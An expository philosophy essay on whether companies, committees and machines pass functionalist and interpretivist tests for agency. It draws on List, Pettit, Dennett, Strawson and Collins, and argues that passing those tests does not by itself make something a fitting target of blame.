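# Functionalist and interpretivist tests for agency, and why passing them is not enough for moral blame

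## What it means to be an agent, and what it means to deserve blame

In philosophy, an agent is something that has goals and a picture of the world, and acts on both. Adult humans are the familiar example, but many philosophers also count some animals, robots and organisations. They call a company, court or university a group agent when it has aims and beliefs of its own, over and above those of its members. If a company is a group agent, perhaps the company itself, and not only its managers, can deserve blame when it does wrong.

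Whatever makes a company an agent seems to make some machines agents too, yet people do not treat the two alike. Suppose a bank sells its elderly customers insurance on which they can never claim. The customers will be angry with the bank, and few people will think them confused. Now suppose that lending software, working as its makers built it, turns the same customers down because of their age. They may swear at the screen, but most of them will look for a person or a company to resent rather than the software. In *I, VOLKSWAGEN*, Stephanie Collins (2022) observed that philosophers who think groups can deserve blame tend to liken groups to complicated robots, and yet we do not hold robots blameworthy. Either we are wrong about companies, or we are wrong about machines, or blame depends on something that the usual tests for agency do not cover. Collins takes the reaction to robots for granted,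 and it would take surveys to find out how many people share it.

### Two tests for agency

Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a minimal account of agency in which an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings based on both. For example, a man who wants tea and believes there is tea in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. Few people would doubt that this man has beliefs and desires, but it is reasonable to doubt that a company or a machine has them, and philosophers use a functionalist and an interpretivist test to settle the question.

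Functionalists test for agency by looking at a thing's internal states. They count any state as a belief if it functions as one within a system, such as by combining with a desire to bring about an action. They define desires the same way. What the states consist of makes no difference. Functionalists also require, as Collins explains in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, that the thing have internal mechanisms for keeping its attitudes coherent, so that it tends not to believe contradictions and tends to want the means to its ends. A bank can meet both requirements. For example, the board sets a profit target, the research department reports that customers want cheaper mortgages, and a pricing committee combines the two and cuts the rate. The target functions as a desire and the report as a belief. If the branches send in figures that contradict the report, the bank has procedures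 for deciding which to go by.

Interpretivists count a thing as an agent if we can explain and predict its behaviour well by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance and, in a line that List quotes, counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from that stance as an intentional system. The bank passes this test too. An analyst who knows nothing about its internal workings can assume that it wants profit and believes its customers will leave for a slightly better rate. When a rival cuts its rate, she predicts that the bank will follow, and she is often right. A volcano fails because physics predicts its eruptions better than attributing desires to it does. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment also fail as a group, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing that they do.

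The two tests can be used together. Christian List and Philip Pettit rely on both in their influential book *Group Agency* (2011), and Collins thinks that passing both gives a thing a stronger claim to be an agent than passing only one, though she does not require both. Some philosophers would reject the argument about companies at this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) traces their doubts to Max Weber, who denied that groups can form the kind of intentions that action needs, and to H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility barbarous. These critics think that anger at the bank is either really anger at bankers or a mistake.

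### Blame as resentment

Much of the modern discussion of blame starts from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), which drew attention to how much we mind what other people's conduct shows about their attitude to us. If a man treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but the contempt will make you resent him in a way that the accident will not. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. Michelle Mason's *Attitudes, Reactive* (2013) describes them as responses to the quality of will, good, ill or indifferent, that people show towards each other and themselves.

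According to Strawson, these attitudes rest on a demand that others show us some goodwill, or at least no ill will or indifferent disregard. When someone flouts this demand, the victim feels resentment, a bystander can feel indignation on the victim's behalf, and the wrongdoer, if he accepts the demand, feels guilt or remorse. Strawson thought that these attitudes come together in human beings, and that anyone who had one of them fully developed without a trace of the others would be far below or far above the common level of humanity.

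We may stop resenting someone who injured us when we learn that he did not know what he was doing or that somebody pushed him. We no longer resent him for this injury, but we still treat him as someone we could resent for another. If we learn instead that he is a small child or has severe delusions, we drop or reduce our ordinary demand that he show us goodwill. Strawson called what replaces this demand the objective attitude. We see the other person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid, and "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him."

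Philosophers now say that the man who was pushed has an excuse, while the small child is exempt. People who decline to blame the lending software treat it as exempt rather than excused. They see it as a thing to repair or switch off, whereas they argue with the bank.

Strawson was writing about human beings, so applying his account to companies requires a further argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one from Deborah Tollefsen, who points out that we feel anger, resentment and indignation towards groups. She argues that we cannot explain this by saying that these emotions are misplaced or are really directed at the members. David Cooper, who defended blaming groups on similar grounds in 1968, admitted that the whole practice might be misguided. The customers' anger shows that they treat the bank as open to blame, but Cooper's caution seems right, because a widespread practice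 can still be mistaken.

Strawson's approach also has rivals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sorts by how they define blame. On cognitive theories, blame is a judgement. Michael Zimmerman, for instance, compares blaming someone to finding a debit in that person's moral ledger. George Sher adds a desire that the person had not done the bad act, and T. M. Scanlon adds a change in one's relationship with the wrongdoer. Other theories identify blame by its function, which may be to protest. Sher's objection to emotional theories is that we can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything about him. R. Jay Wallace's line of reply is that we are then only judging Nero to be blameworthy, which is less than blaming him.

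How we define blame matters for whether machines can be blamed. If blaming something means recording a fault against it, we can blame a thing that could never know or care. But to resent something is to demand something of it, which raises the question of what kind of thing can receive a demand. Collins follows Strawson in taking blame to be a set of attitudes such as anger, resentment and indignation, and she calls a thing blameworthy when those attitudes towards it are apt.

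### Blame, cause, liability and usefulness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside the everyday sense of "blame" that only names a cause, as when a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour or a cat for a broken vase. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* points out that even a person can be answerable for an act without being at fault for it. If a driver swerves to miss a child and crushes a parked bicycle, the owner can fairly ask her for an explanation, but he has no grounds for resentment once she has given it.

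Legal liability is different again, because a court can order a company to pay for damage without anyone having to resent the company. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, connects responsibility to liability. He argues that groups which are moral agents can bear responsibility for their actions, and takes this to support corporate liability in civil and even criminal law. In this argument responsibility is a reason for liability, so the two cannot be the same thing.

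Liability can also pass from one party to another. For autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, List proposes that regulators should require either that engineers build the system to function as a moral agent or that there is an arrangement to transfer liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, objects that the demand for "moral" AI is too onerous, and that transfer agreements can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only by drawing on some independent justification for holding a group responsible. Whoever is right about regulation, a contract does not transfer blame. For example, if I harm someone out of contempt, an insurer who has agreed to pay for the harm does not take on my contempt.

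Whether blame is useful is a further question. Strawson framed his essay as a dispute between "optimists", who justify blame and punishment by their good effects on behaviour, and "pessimists", who reply that this is not even the right sort of basis. He objected that the optimists describe the practice only in terms of policy, treatment and control, which belong to the objective attitude, and so leave out part of what makes it moral condemnation. Scholars disagree about how far he meant this objection to reach. McGeer (2014) reads him as a consequentialist, someone who justifies a practice at least partly by its results.

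Collins separates whether something is blameworthy from whether anyone ought to blame it. For her, blameworthiness depends only on the thing and what it did. Blaming someone may therefore be apt even if nobody ought to do it, because it would make matters worse or because no one has the standing to do it (the usual example is a critic guilty of the same offence). Conversely, there may be reason to blame something that does not deserve it. Public anger may push a company into reform, and if stern words to a chatbot improved its next answer, that would be a reason to use them but would not show that the chatbot deserved them.

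Philosophers also speak of forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who should repair a harm and prevent the next one. This responsibility can fall to someone who did nothing wrong.

### Moral agents, moral patients and feeling

A moral agent is an agent that can have duties and respond to moral reasons. A moral patient is something to which others can owe duties. It can benefit or suffer, it can have rights, and its interests count for their own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. According to Collins, most philosophers of group agency think that companies are moral agents but not moral patients. On this view, a bank can owe its customers honest dealing, but we owe the bank nothing for its own sake, and its rights, such as the right to own property, exist to serve human beings. Collins disputes this view of companies' rights.

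On the majority view, companies lack phenomenal consciousness, or feeling for short. A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences that feel like something to it, such as tasting a lemon, being cold or seeing red. How a state feels is distinct from what it does. When you touch a hot pan, a signal makes you pull your hand away, and it also hurts. An engineer can use a heat sensor to make a robot arm pull away too, but that doesn't settle whether the arm feels pain. Similarly, guilt leads you to apologise and resolve to do better, and it also brings a pang. In the bank example above, nothing that counted towards either test required feeling.

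Some theorists deny that the distinction is so clear, because they think feeling is itself a matter of how a system is organised. One such theory ties consciousness to the integration of information, and Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that on this theory even the United States could be conscious. List has answered that such groups do not integrate information in the required way. Collins agrees with the majority that whatever underlies feeling in humans and other animals is not present at the group level in any realistic organisation.

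Several philosophers reject the idea that feeling matters only for being a moral patient and reasoning only for being a moral agent. Matthew Baddorf, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that groups lack consciousness, therefore lack minds, and so are not the kind of thing we should hold accountable.

Collins's position is more selective, because she does not treat moral agency as a single capacity. It includes acting, reasoning about right and wrong, having duties and being open to blame, and an agent may have some of these without the others. She has argued elsewhere that a group's decision-making procedures, which a functionalist can describe in full, are enough for it to act and have duties, but it does not follow that they are enough for it to deserve blame. As a rough parallel, a six-year-old can have a duty not to hit her brother well before she is a fitting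 target for the indignation we would direct at an adult. Strawson described the way parents treat children as a shifting compromise between the objective attitude and the full range of human attitudes. List likewise warns that being an intentional agent is not enough to be a moral agent.

Philosophers disagree about what blame requires beyond agency. Collins proposes a felt awareness of having done wrong. Others look to moral understanding or to the agent's history, and some think that nothing more is needed. If a toy robot, a committee, an autonomous weapon, Volkswagen or a swarm of AI agents passes the tests for agency, we can ask the same question of each: what more, if anything, would have to be true of it before it deserved our resentment?

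## A robot that sets cylinders upright: how the two tests work

List and Pettit introduce their account of agency with a small robot on a tabletop. Whenever one of the cylinders on the table is lying on its side, the robot rolls to it and sets it upright. It does nothing else. This simple case has an advantage over a bank because the robot contains no people whose beliefs and desires we might mistake for its own.

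The robot needs receptors to scan the table and register which cylinders have fallen, and wheels, a gripper and a lever to set them upright. It must also be able to adjust these parts to cylinders of different sizes at different distances. If it also stores the goal of having every cylinder upright, it fits List's minimal account of agency, because it acts whenever its readings of the table do not match that goal. A security camera does not fit this account because it has readings but no goal, and neither does a clockwork toy that raises its arm every ten seconds, because it moves without any reading of its surroundings.

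### Three standards of rationality

List and Pettit also expect an agent to meet three standards of rationality. In *Can Groups Be Agents?*, a study of their theory, Kang (2015) describes these as standards for how an agent's attitudes connect with the facts, with each other and with its actions.

Suppose the sun comes out and the robot's receptors register the shadow of an upright cylinder as a fallen cylinder. The robot drives up to the shadow and closes its gripper on nothing. Its action makes sense given its usual goal and its reading, but the reading is false, so its attitudes fail to fit the facts.

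A robot with two cameras could also fail by holding contradictory beliefs. This would happen if one camera registered a cylinder as upright, the other registered it as fallen, and the robot stored both readings. Its desires could conflict too, if its goals were to stand every cylinder up and to keep the tallest one flat.

Finally, the robot might register the fallen cylinder correctly, have a clear path to it and still drive to the far corner and spin. Its beliefs and desires would then be sound, but it would not be acting as they require or permit.

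People fail all three standards every day, and we could still recognise a robot that occasionally failed them as wanting its cylinders upright. If it failed them constantly, we could no longer say what it believed or wanted, because no set of beliefs and desires would fit what it did.

### Testing the robot from outside and from inside

Dennett set out the interpretivist procedure in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We first treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals, and check whether it does.

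*Two theories of group agency* (Strohmaier 2019) describes a thought experiment in which an observer sees the robot for the first time. The robot's receptors point at the tabletop, so she reasons that it ought to have beliefs about which cylinders have fallen, and none about the weather. It has spent ten minutes setting cylinders upright, so presumably it wants them upright. She predicts that if she knocks one over, the robot will pick it up, and it does.

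She can make the test harder. If she puts a book between the robot and the fallen cylinder, a robot that wants the cylinder upright should go round the book. If she knocks a cylinder over behind a screen, the robot should stay where it is, because it ought not to believe anything has fallen. When a prediction fails, she can change the beliefs or desires she has assigned. For example, if the robot leaves red cylinders on their sides, it may not want them upright, or may be unable to detect red. She could find out by watching whether it steers around the red ones or bumps into them.

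Interpretivists treat an interpreter's successful predictions as settling whether the robot has beliefs and desires, not just as evidence of something hidden inside it. As Strohmaier formulates their principle, a thing has beliefs and desires if and only if an idealised interpreter, who knows everything about its behaviour and can process all of it, would successfully predict that behaviour by ascribing them to it. On this view, the robot's wiring might help the interpreter guess what it will do next, but it does not determine what the robot believes.

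Functionalists would examine how the robot's internal states function. In Strohmaier's example, the belief that it is raining is a state that responds to evidence of rain and, together with other states such as a desire to stay dry, leads to carrying an umbrella. A complete definition would also describe the desire, and any other mental state it mentions, by causes and effects, so that no mental words remained. Philosophers call such a definition a Ramsey sentence.

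A functionalist would look in the robot for a state that appears when a cylinder falls, disappears when the cylinder is upright again, and sends the robot towards the cylinder when combined with the goal. An engineer could test this by changing the goal setting from "upright" to "flat". If the same readings now lead the robot to knock cylinders over, they serve whatever desire the agent has, as beliefs do.

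### The chess computer and the thermostat

The intentional stance is one of three that Dennett distinguished. From the physical stance, we predict a thing's behavior from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers built it to do. Dennett used a chess computer to show why we sometimes need the intentional stance too. In principle we could predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, but the calculation would be impractical, and even its programmers might struggle to predict the move from the program. A fairly good player can look at the board, assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and foresee that it will move its queen out of danger.

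Once we know that a thermostat turns the heating on below a set temperature, we can predict what it will do. We could also say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but this adds nothing and might mislead us into wondering whether its mood will affect how it works.

Dennett saw no sharp line here between thermostats and chess computers. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagined giving a thermostat more and more ways to sense and affect its surroundings, and denied that there was any one moment at which it would begin to represent the world.

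List and Pettit's robot is closer to the thermostat than to the chess computer. Strohmaier says that ascribing beliefs and a desire to it explains more than describing it without them. This is plausible when the table has books and screens on it, because a single belief and a single desire account for many different routes. On a bare table with one cylinder, "it picks up whatever falls over" seems to explain its behavior just as well. Strohmaier mentions that one might require the intentional stance to predict better than the alternatives, but he leaves this out of his principle to keep it simple. Whether the robot passes depends on this requirement, and without something like it the thermostat would pass too.

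### Does the test let in too much?

Critics have long complained that interpretivism counts too many things as agents. For example, we can perfectly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be there. Dennett answered that attributing this desire to the lectern gives us no predictive power we did not already have.

Dennett developed the answer in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing them item by item. Suppose we film the robot for a day. We could list the colour of every point in every frame. We could also say that the robot goes to each fallen cylinder by a clear path and sets it upright, and then list the exceptions. The second description is much shorter, and anyone who has it can reconstruct most of what happened. On Dennett's account, the pattern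 is there whether or not anyone notices it, and a few mistakes by the robot do not make it less real. Treating the lectern as an agent gives no shorter description than "it did not move".

List similarly argues that organised groups really are agents. He thinks that if we cannot explain what a firm does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because they need them in their explanations.

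Appealing to real patterns does not answer every counterexample. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with a radio receiver in place of a brain. A computer on Mars controls the body so well that it behaves like an ordinary person. The pattern in its behaviour is as real as the pattern in ours, yet Peacocke considered the body a mere puppet. Bruno Mölder, who defends interpretivism, replies that our everyday psychology was never meant for things with empty heads. This reply gives up much of interpretivism's appeal, which was that we could judge by performance without looking inside heads. A better reply might be that there is an agent here, but it includes the computer on Mars.

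Strohmaier also gives the example of humanity. We can roughly predict what humanity will do by supposing that it intends to heat the planet, but it is not an agent with that intention. List and Pettit can exclude it by their standards of rationality, because humanity also closes coal plants, which conflicts with the supposed intention. Tollefsen goes further and requires that an agent produce language we can interpret. This requirement excludes humanity too, but it would also exclude the tabletop robot, which produces no language.

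### A machine that looks up its answers

The functionalist and interpretivist tests give different results for a machine that Ned Block described in 1981. Block was attacking the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if its typed conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. List notes that the Turing test closely resembles Dennett's test, since both depend on how a thing's behaviour looks to an observer.

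Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour, and store them in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. The machine could discuss grief or cricket as well as its programmers, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

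We can also build the tabletop robot with an enormous lookup table in place of readings and a goal. The table lists every possible sequence of camera images with a movement next to each. Our observer would see no difference and would predict both robots equally well, but the engineer would find no goal setting to change. To make the robot lay cylinders flat, he would have to write a new table. Nothing in this robot functions as a belief that could serve different desires at different times, so a functionalist can say that it has no beliefs. An interpretivist who judges only by behaviour has to say that it has as many as the original.

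There are far too many of Block's conversations for anyone to store. His point was about what intelligence is, so he only needed storing them to be possible in principle. But the practical difficulty matters when we ask whether an actual machine is an agent. A machine that handles a great variety of situations is almost certainly not looking up complete answers, so its behaviour is good evidence of how it works inside, though not proof.

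### Two committees with the same members

Strohmaier thinks functionalism also handles groups better than interpretivism does. He imagines a philosophy department that picks the members of each committee by drawing five names from an urn and then putting them back. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee end up with the same five people. They are still two committees because they have different duties.

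Strohmaier counts what members do as a group's outward behaviour only if it involves something outside the group. Emailing the students counts, but talking among themselves in a meeting does not, just as the activity of neurons does not count as a person's behaviour. So these committees share all their outward behaviour. When the five members send round a text on teaching methods, both committees have sent it, though only the teaching committee intended to. An interpretivist can point to the signature on the email to tell which committee meant to send it. But if the teaching committee decides, as a prank, to hide alarm clocks around the department so that they go off during lectures, nothing the five do outside the meeting shows which committee had the idea.

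The interpretivist can reply that the committees are disposed to reveal it. If someone threatened to fire them, the members would admit that it was the teaching committee. Strohmaier accepts this reply, so he constructs a case where it does not apply. Each committee can now dissolve itself or the other merely by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that if a coin lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself, and if tails, the other. It lands heads, and both committees cease to exist at once. Before the toss they had no settled intention to reveal, and afterwards there are no committees left to reveal one. Yet the five people know that each committee dissolved itself, because they were there. Strohmaier concludes that we can identify the intentions only by looking at how the groups work inside.

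Much depends on where Strohmaier draws the line between the inside and outside of a group. Neither Tollefsen nor List and Pettit draw one, so he proposes his own and admits that it needs sharpening. An interpretivist could instead count what members say in meetings as the group's behaviour. Strohmaier objects that interpretivism would then hardly differ from functionalism and would no longer be interesting, though that would not make it false. He has some support from Tollefsen, who thinks we can predict how the Ford Motor Company will respond to a rise in fuel prices while ignoring what its individual managers do.

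An interpretivist could also say that there is no fact about which committee dissolved which. Dennett was willing to accept that some ascriptions are indeterminate in this way. Strohmaier replies that it does not seem indeterminate to the members. They know how the coin landed, but the two sides dispute whether that settles what the committees intended. The interpretivist loses little by denying that it does, since both committees would have vanished either way. It matters more which committee was behind the alarm clocks, and the interpretivist can answer that question. A lecturer whose class the clocks ruined has grounds to resent the teaching committee but not the public engagement committee.

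Functionalists also have to explain what makes an intention belong to one committee and not the other, since the same five people do the thinking for both. Strohmaier suggests that the intention might need a causal link to the committee's representation of itself, but he offers this only as one option and admits that it would need independent support. His argument therefore gives functionalists a modest advantage, because it offers a possible way to tell the two committees' intentions apart. It does not show that interpretivists count non-agents as agents, because both committees can be agents on either theory. Functionalists and interpretivists disagree only about what the committees intended.

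### Why Collins uses both tests

For Strohmaier, functionalism and interpretivism are competing theories of what makes it true that something has a belief, and Block's machine shows that they cannot both be right about every case. Collins uses them as tests, and she sees no need to choose between them in order to argue that a group is an agent. She notes that List and Pettit begin with outward performance, as they do with the robot, and then spend most of their book on the internal mechanisms of groups. (Strohmaier thinks that they are interpretivists underneath, and that they call themselves functionalists only in an unusually broad sense.)

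The tests are complementary because they draw on different evidence. Someone buying a used car can drive it and look under the bonnet. Each inspection might reveal a fault that the other misses, so passing both gives her a better reason to buy the car than passing either alone. Similarly, finding internal mechanisms that form a company's attitudes and keep them coherent weakens the suspicion that the company merely looks like an agent from outside. If we can also predict its behaviour by treating it as a single agent, we have less reason to doubt that those mechanisms amount to agency.

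Collins is right not to require both tests. It would be odd if a machine or a company failed to be an agent just because we couldn't open the machine or get the company's minutes. She also leaves room for other tests, such as a representationalist one that Kendy Hess argues groups can pass. Things that behave flexibly usually have the kind of inner states that functionalists look for, so the second test adds less than it would if the results were unrelated. But it does add something, especially for anyone undecided between the two theories.

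### Why nobody blames the robot

List and Pettit's robot arguably passes both tests when there are a few obstacles on the table. Suppose a glassblower lays a hot glass tube on the table to cool, and the robot stands it on end and shatters it. She may swear at the robot, and she may well resent the colleague who left it switched on. But if she still resented the robot the next morning, her friends would think she had misunderstood what it was.

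The robot's only goal concerns the position of cylinders, and none of its states represent the glassblower or the value of her work. A person who saw that the tube was cooling and stood it up anyway would have shown the indifference that Strawson thought we resent. The robot didn't take her into account either, but it was unable to.

Dennett distinguished treating something as rational from treating it as a person. In 1971 he suggested there might be a further, "truly moral stance toward the system", which presupposes the intentional stance and also views the system as a person. List and Pettit hold that an agent is responsible only if, among other things, it can make judgements about right and wrong. As Collins points out, the tabletop robot seems to lack this capacity. It can tell an upright cylinder from a fallen one, but it cannot judge whether it ought to leave one lying down. That is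 enough to explain why we do not blame this robot, but we would need another reason not to blame a machine that could make such judgements.

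## A committee whose votes contradict each other: how a group can pass

Unlike the tabletop robot, the members of a committee can tell right from wrong. But when we talk about what a committee believes, we may mean only what most of its members believe. In that case the committee has no beliefs of its own, and we have no reason to resent it rather than its members. List and Pettit answer with an example in which a group can stay consistent only by rejecting something most of its members believe.

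List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine a company that belongs to its employees. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They will buy the guard if the danger is serious, the guard would work and everyone can bear the loss of pay, but not otherwise. Three employees, A, B and C, hold these views:

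| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the cost bearable? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |

Each employee has a good reason to vote against buying the guard. A thinks it is useless, B thinks there is little danger, and C thinks the cost is too high. But if the company adopts the majority view on every question, it will believe that the danger is serious, that the guard would work, that the cost is bearable and that it should not buy the guard. Holding all four views contradicts its own policy. This happens because a different pair of employees makes up the majority on each of the first three questions.

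The employees could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the purchase, which they would unanimously reject. They could also use the premise-based procedure, in which they vote only on the first three questions, the premises, and let the answer to the last one follow. The company then concludes that it should buy the guard, although A, B and C all think it should not.

Many groups have to give reasons for what they do, so running a company this way is less perverse than it may seem. Suppose a promotions committee's only criteria are that a candidate be qualified, experienced and easy to work with. If it found that a candidate met all three and then turned her down, it could not give her a reason.

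### Why a different voting rule does not help

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already noticed the same problem in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if he had a valid contract and broke it. One judge finds that the contract was valid but that he did not break it. Another finds that he did what the contract forbade, but that it was not valid. The third finds both a valid contract and a breach. Two of the three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but two also hold that he is not liable.

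List and Pettit proved that the problem does not depend on majority voting. They considered every possible rule for turning the judgements of members into the judgements of a group, and asked whether any could meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works whatever the members think, as long as each member's own judgements are rational.
- **Anonymity:** the rule gives every member's judgements the same weight.
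- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

List and Pettit also required the group's judgements to be rational. The group must have a view on every question, never accept both a statement and its denial, and accept whatever follows from the statements it accepts. They proved that no rule can satisfy all these requirements. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people that has to judge two separate statements and whether both are true.

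The three judges show why. Two of them accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two deny that there was both a contract and a breach. Because the rule has to treat judges equally and questions alike, the support of two judges must be enough for all three of these statements or for none of them. If two are enough, the court accepts the contract, accepts the breach and denies that there were both. If two are not enough, the court does not accept the denial. Since it must have a view, it has to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, and therefore that there was a contract. But only two judges support that last statement, and we supposed that two were not enough.

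A group therefore has to give something up. Majority voting causes no contradictions when members' views line up in a suitable way, so they could try to reach agreement, but they cannot count on succeeding. The group could let one person decide everything, but its views would then be that person's. It could also accept only what all its members accept. A, B and C would then reject the guard, but their company would have no view on the danger, the guard's effectiveness or the cost. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the members' votes settle only the premises, which then settle the conclusion.

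### What the company believes

For a functionalist, the company's belief that it should buy the guard might be an entry in the minutes. The secretary writes the entry because of how the votes on the premises came out, and the entry leads the payroll clerk to withhold the rise and the buyer to order the guard, even if neither was at the meeting. Nothing in the minds of A, B or C plays this causal role, since all three believe the company should not buy the guard.

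We also can't work out what the company believes just by asking its employees. If they had voted directly on the purchase, the same opinions would have led the company to reject it. We need to know how the company turns opinions into decisions, which is the kind of internal mechanism functionalists look for.

A group's attitudes also have to stay coherent over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If its members vote on each issue without considering the earlier votes, the party may be unable to keep all its promises. A party could prevent this by having a committee compare every proposal with its existing commitments and send back any that conflict. Without a safeguard like this, it would resemble the robot whose two cameras disagreed.

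The theorem removes one reason for denying that groups are agents, the idea that a group's beliefs can always be the beliefs of most of its members. It does not show that any group is an agent. A spreadsheet can produce consistent results by applying the premise-based procedure to the votes of three strangers who have no common goal and will never act together.

Long before List and Pettit published their theorem, Peter French argued that companies are agents, based on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, in his 1984 account, organised groups have procedures for choosing a course of action rationally, enforce stricter standards of conduct than people face elsewhere, and have defined roles that give their holders certain powers. For example, a purchasing manager who signs an order for a guard commits her company to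 paying for it, but her neighbour could not do so by signing the same form, because he does not hold her role.

French called a group of this kind a conglomerate, meaning that its identity is more than the identities of its members. A mere collection of people, such as a bus queue, is an aggregate. The employees' company could still exist and owe money for the guard after A, B and C had all retired. French's account explains how a decision by individuals can count as a decision by a company. List and Pettit add that the company's decision may differ from the one each individual would have made.

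### Tollefsen's case from the outside

Deborah Tollefsen has made the interpretivist case for organisations. We often explain what they do by their beliefs and goals, and these explanations work.

Sceptics reply that such talk is shorthand, and that "Microsoft intends to increase profits", in List's example, just means that its managers, directors or shareholders intend to. But the voting example shows that this translation sometimes fails. Suppose a supplier wants to predict whether the employees' company will order a guard. If he asks A, B and C whether it should, all three will say no, and he will wrongly expect no order. He will predict the order correctly if he treats the company as a single agent that considers the danger serious, the guard effective and the cost bearable.

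Social scientists also treat organisations as agents. List points out that economists apply their model of a rational, self-interested individual to firms, and that a profit-maximising firm may fit it better than any human being does. Theorists of international relations have modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List does not count everyone who acts together as a group agent. When workers strike or villagers cooperate to provide something they all need, he thinks the individuals are still the agents. But a group can be an agent even if its members disagree bitterly about its aims, as long as we need to treat it as one to explain its overall behaviour.

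Tollefsen also thinks that people who deliberate on behalf of an organisation take up its point of view instead of their own. A might tell a meeting, "We've agreed that it's dangerous and that the guard works, so we have to buy it," and then go home and complain that the guard is useless. This would not be dishonest, because at the meeting she was working out what the company should do given its beliefs.

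The success of these models does not settle whether groups are really agents. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) says that theorists who model states as agents usually regard this as a useful fiction. He adopts Dennett's principle that we should attribute no more of a mind to something than we need to explain its behaviour. He thinks that List and Pettit also accept this principle and therefore have to show that we cannot explain a group's behaviour just as well by looking at its members.

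### From agency to moral agency

Neither test for agency, as described so far, involves morality, but Collins explains how philosophers extend both to moral agency. On the functionalist version, a group is a moral agent if its internal mechanisms enable it to reach more or less correct attitudes towards moral propositions. For example, a hospital might have an ethics committee that hears complaints, compares them with earlier cases and can stop a treatment. On the interpretivist version, a group is a moral agent if we make good sense of its behaviour by attributing to it the capacity for correct moral attitudes. Someone who knew nothing about the committee might still notice that the hospital turned down profitable treatments that would have harmed patients.

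Collins thinks some of what a bank does calls for such an explanation, because even the most ruthless companies pay lip service to morality in their mission statements and advertising. She thinks we can explain this well by attributing to them a capacity for correct moral attitudes, which is enough for moral agency even if they seldom exercise it.

This is weak evidence. A bank that wanted only profit, and believed that customers like to hear about ethics, would publish the same mission statement. It would need to know what its customers think is right, but it would not need to judge that anything is right. We would learn more from a case where the two explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose the bank discovers that it has overcharged some customers who would never find out, and repays them. This is hard to explain by a desire for profit, especially if the bank does not publicise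 the repayment.

Collins is right, however, to separate having a capacity from exercising it. Someone who never keeps his promises may understand what a promise is, and we resent him partly because he understands. If a bank can recognise that it is cheating its customers, it is not excused because it rarely acts on that recognition.

### List and Pettit's three conditions

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit set out three conditions for an agent to be responsible in the sense that makes it open to blame:

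- **A morally significant choice:** the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- **The capacity to judge:** the agent has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to make moral judgements about its options.
- **Control:** the agent has the control that it needs to choose between them.

Organisations plainly face morally significant choices. The employees' company has to decide whether to protect people from electrocution.

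List and Pettit argue that groups can have the capacity to judge because their members, who make moral judgements in their own lives, can propose moral statements for the group to consider. For example, A could propose that the company owes its workers protection from any serious danger it can afford to remove. The others could vote on this as they voted on the guard, and the company could treat the result as a premise in later decisions. The company's moral judgement would depend on its members, but Collins argues that it would not be merely theirs, just as a cake is not merely one of its ingredients.

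The members' judgements of right and wrong must also be able to affect what the group decides. If a company's rules forbade its board to consider anything except profit, the company would have no way of using its directors' moral judgement, even if they were all decent people. It would be more like the tabletop robot, and we would have reason to direct our anger at whoever wrote the rules.

Control is harder to establish, because a company can do nothing unless a person does something. List and Pettit reply that philosophers have to explain control for individuals too, and that they see no special reason why a group could not have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that to justify blaming groups, we need to know what a group's control consists in and whether it is possible.

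Part of List and Pettit's answer is that a group and its members can both have control, in different ways. They call the group a programming cause and the individual an implementing cause. Suppose a company requires whoever is on duty to shut down a machine that sparks. Maria is on duty tonight and presses the switch, so she is the implementing cause of the shutdown. The company is the programming cause because, under its rule, someone else would have pressed the switch if Maria had been ill.

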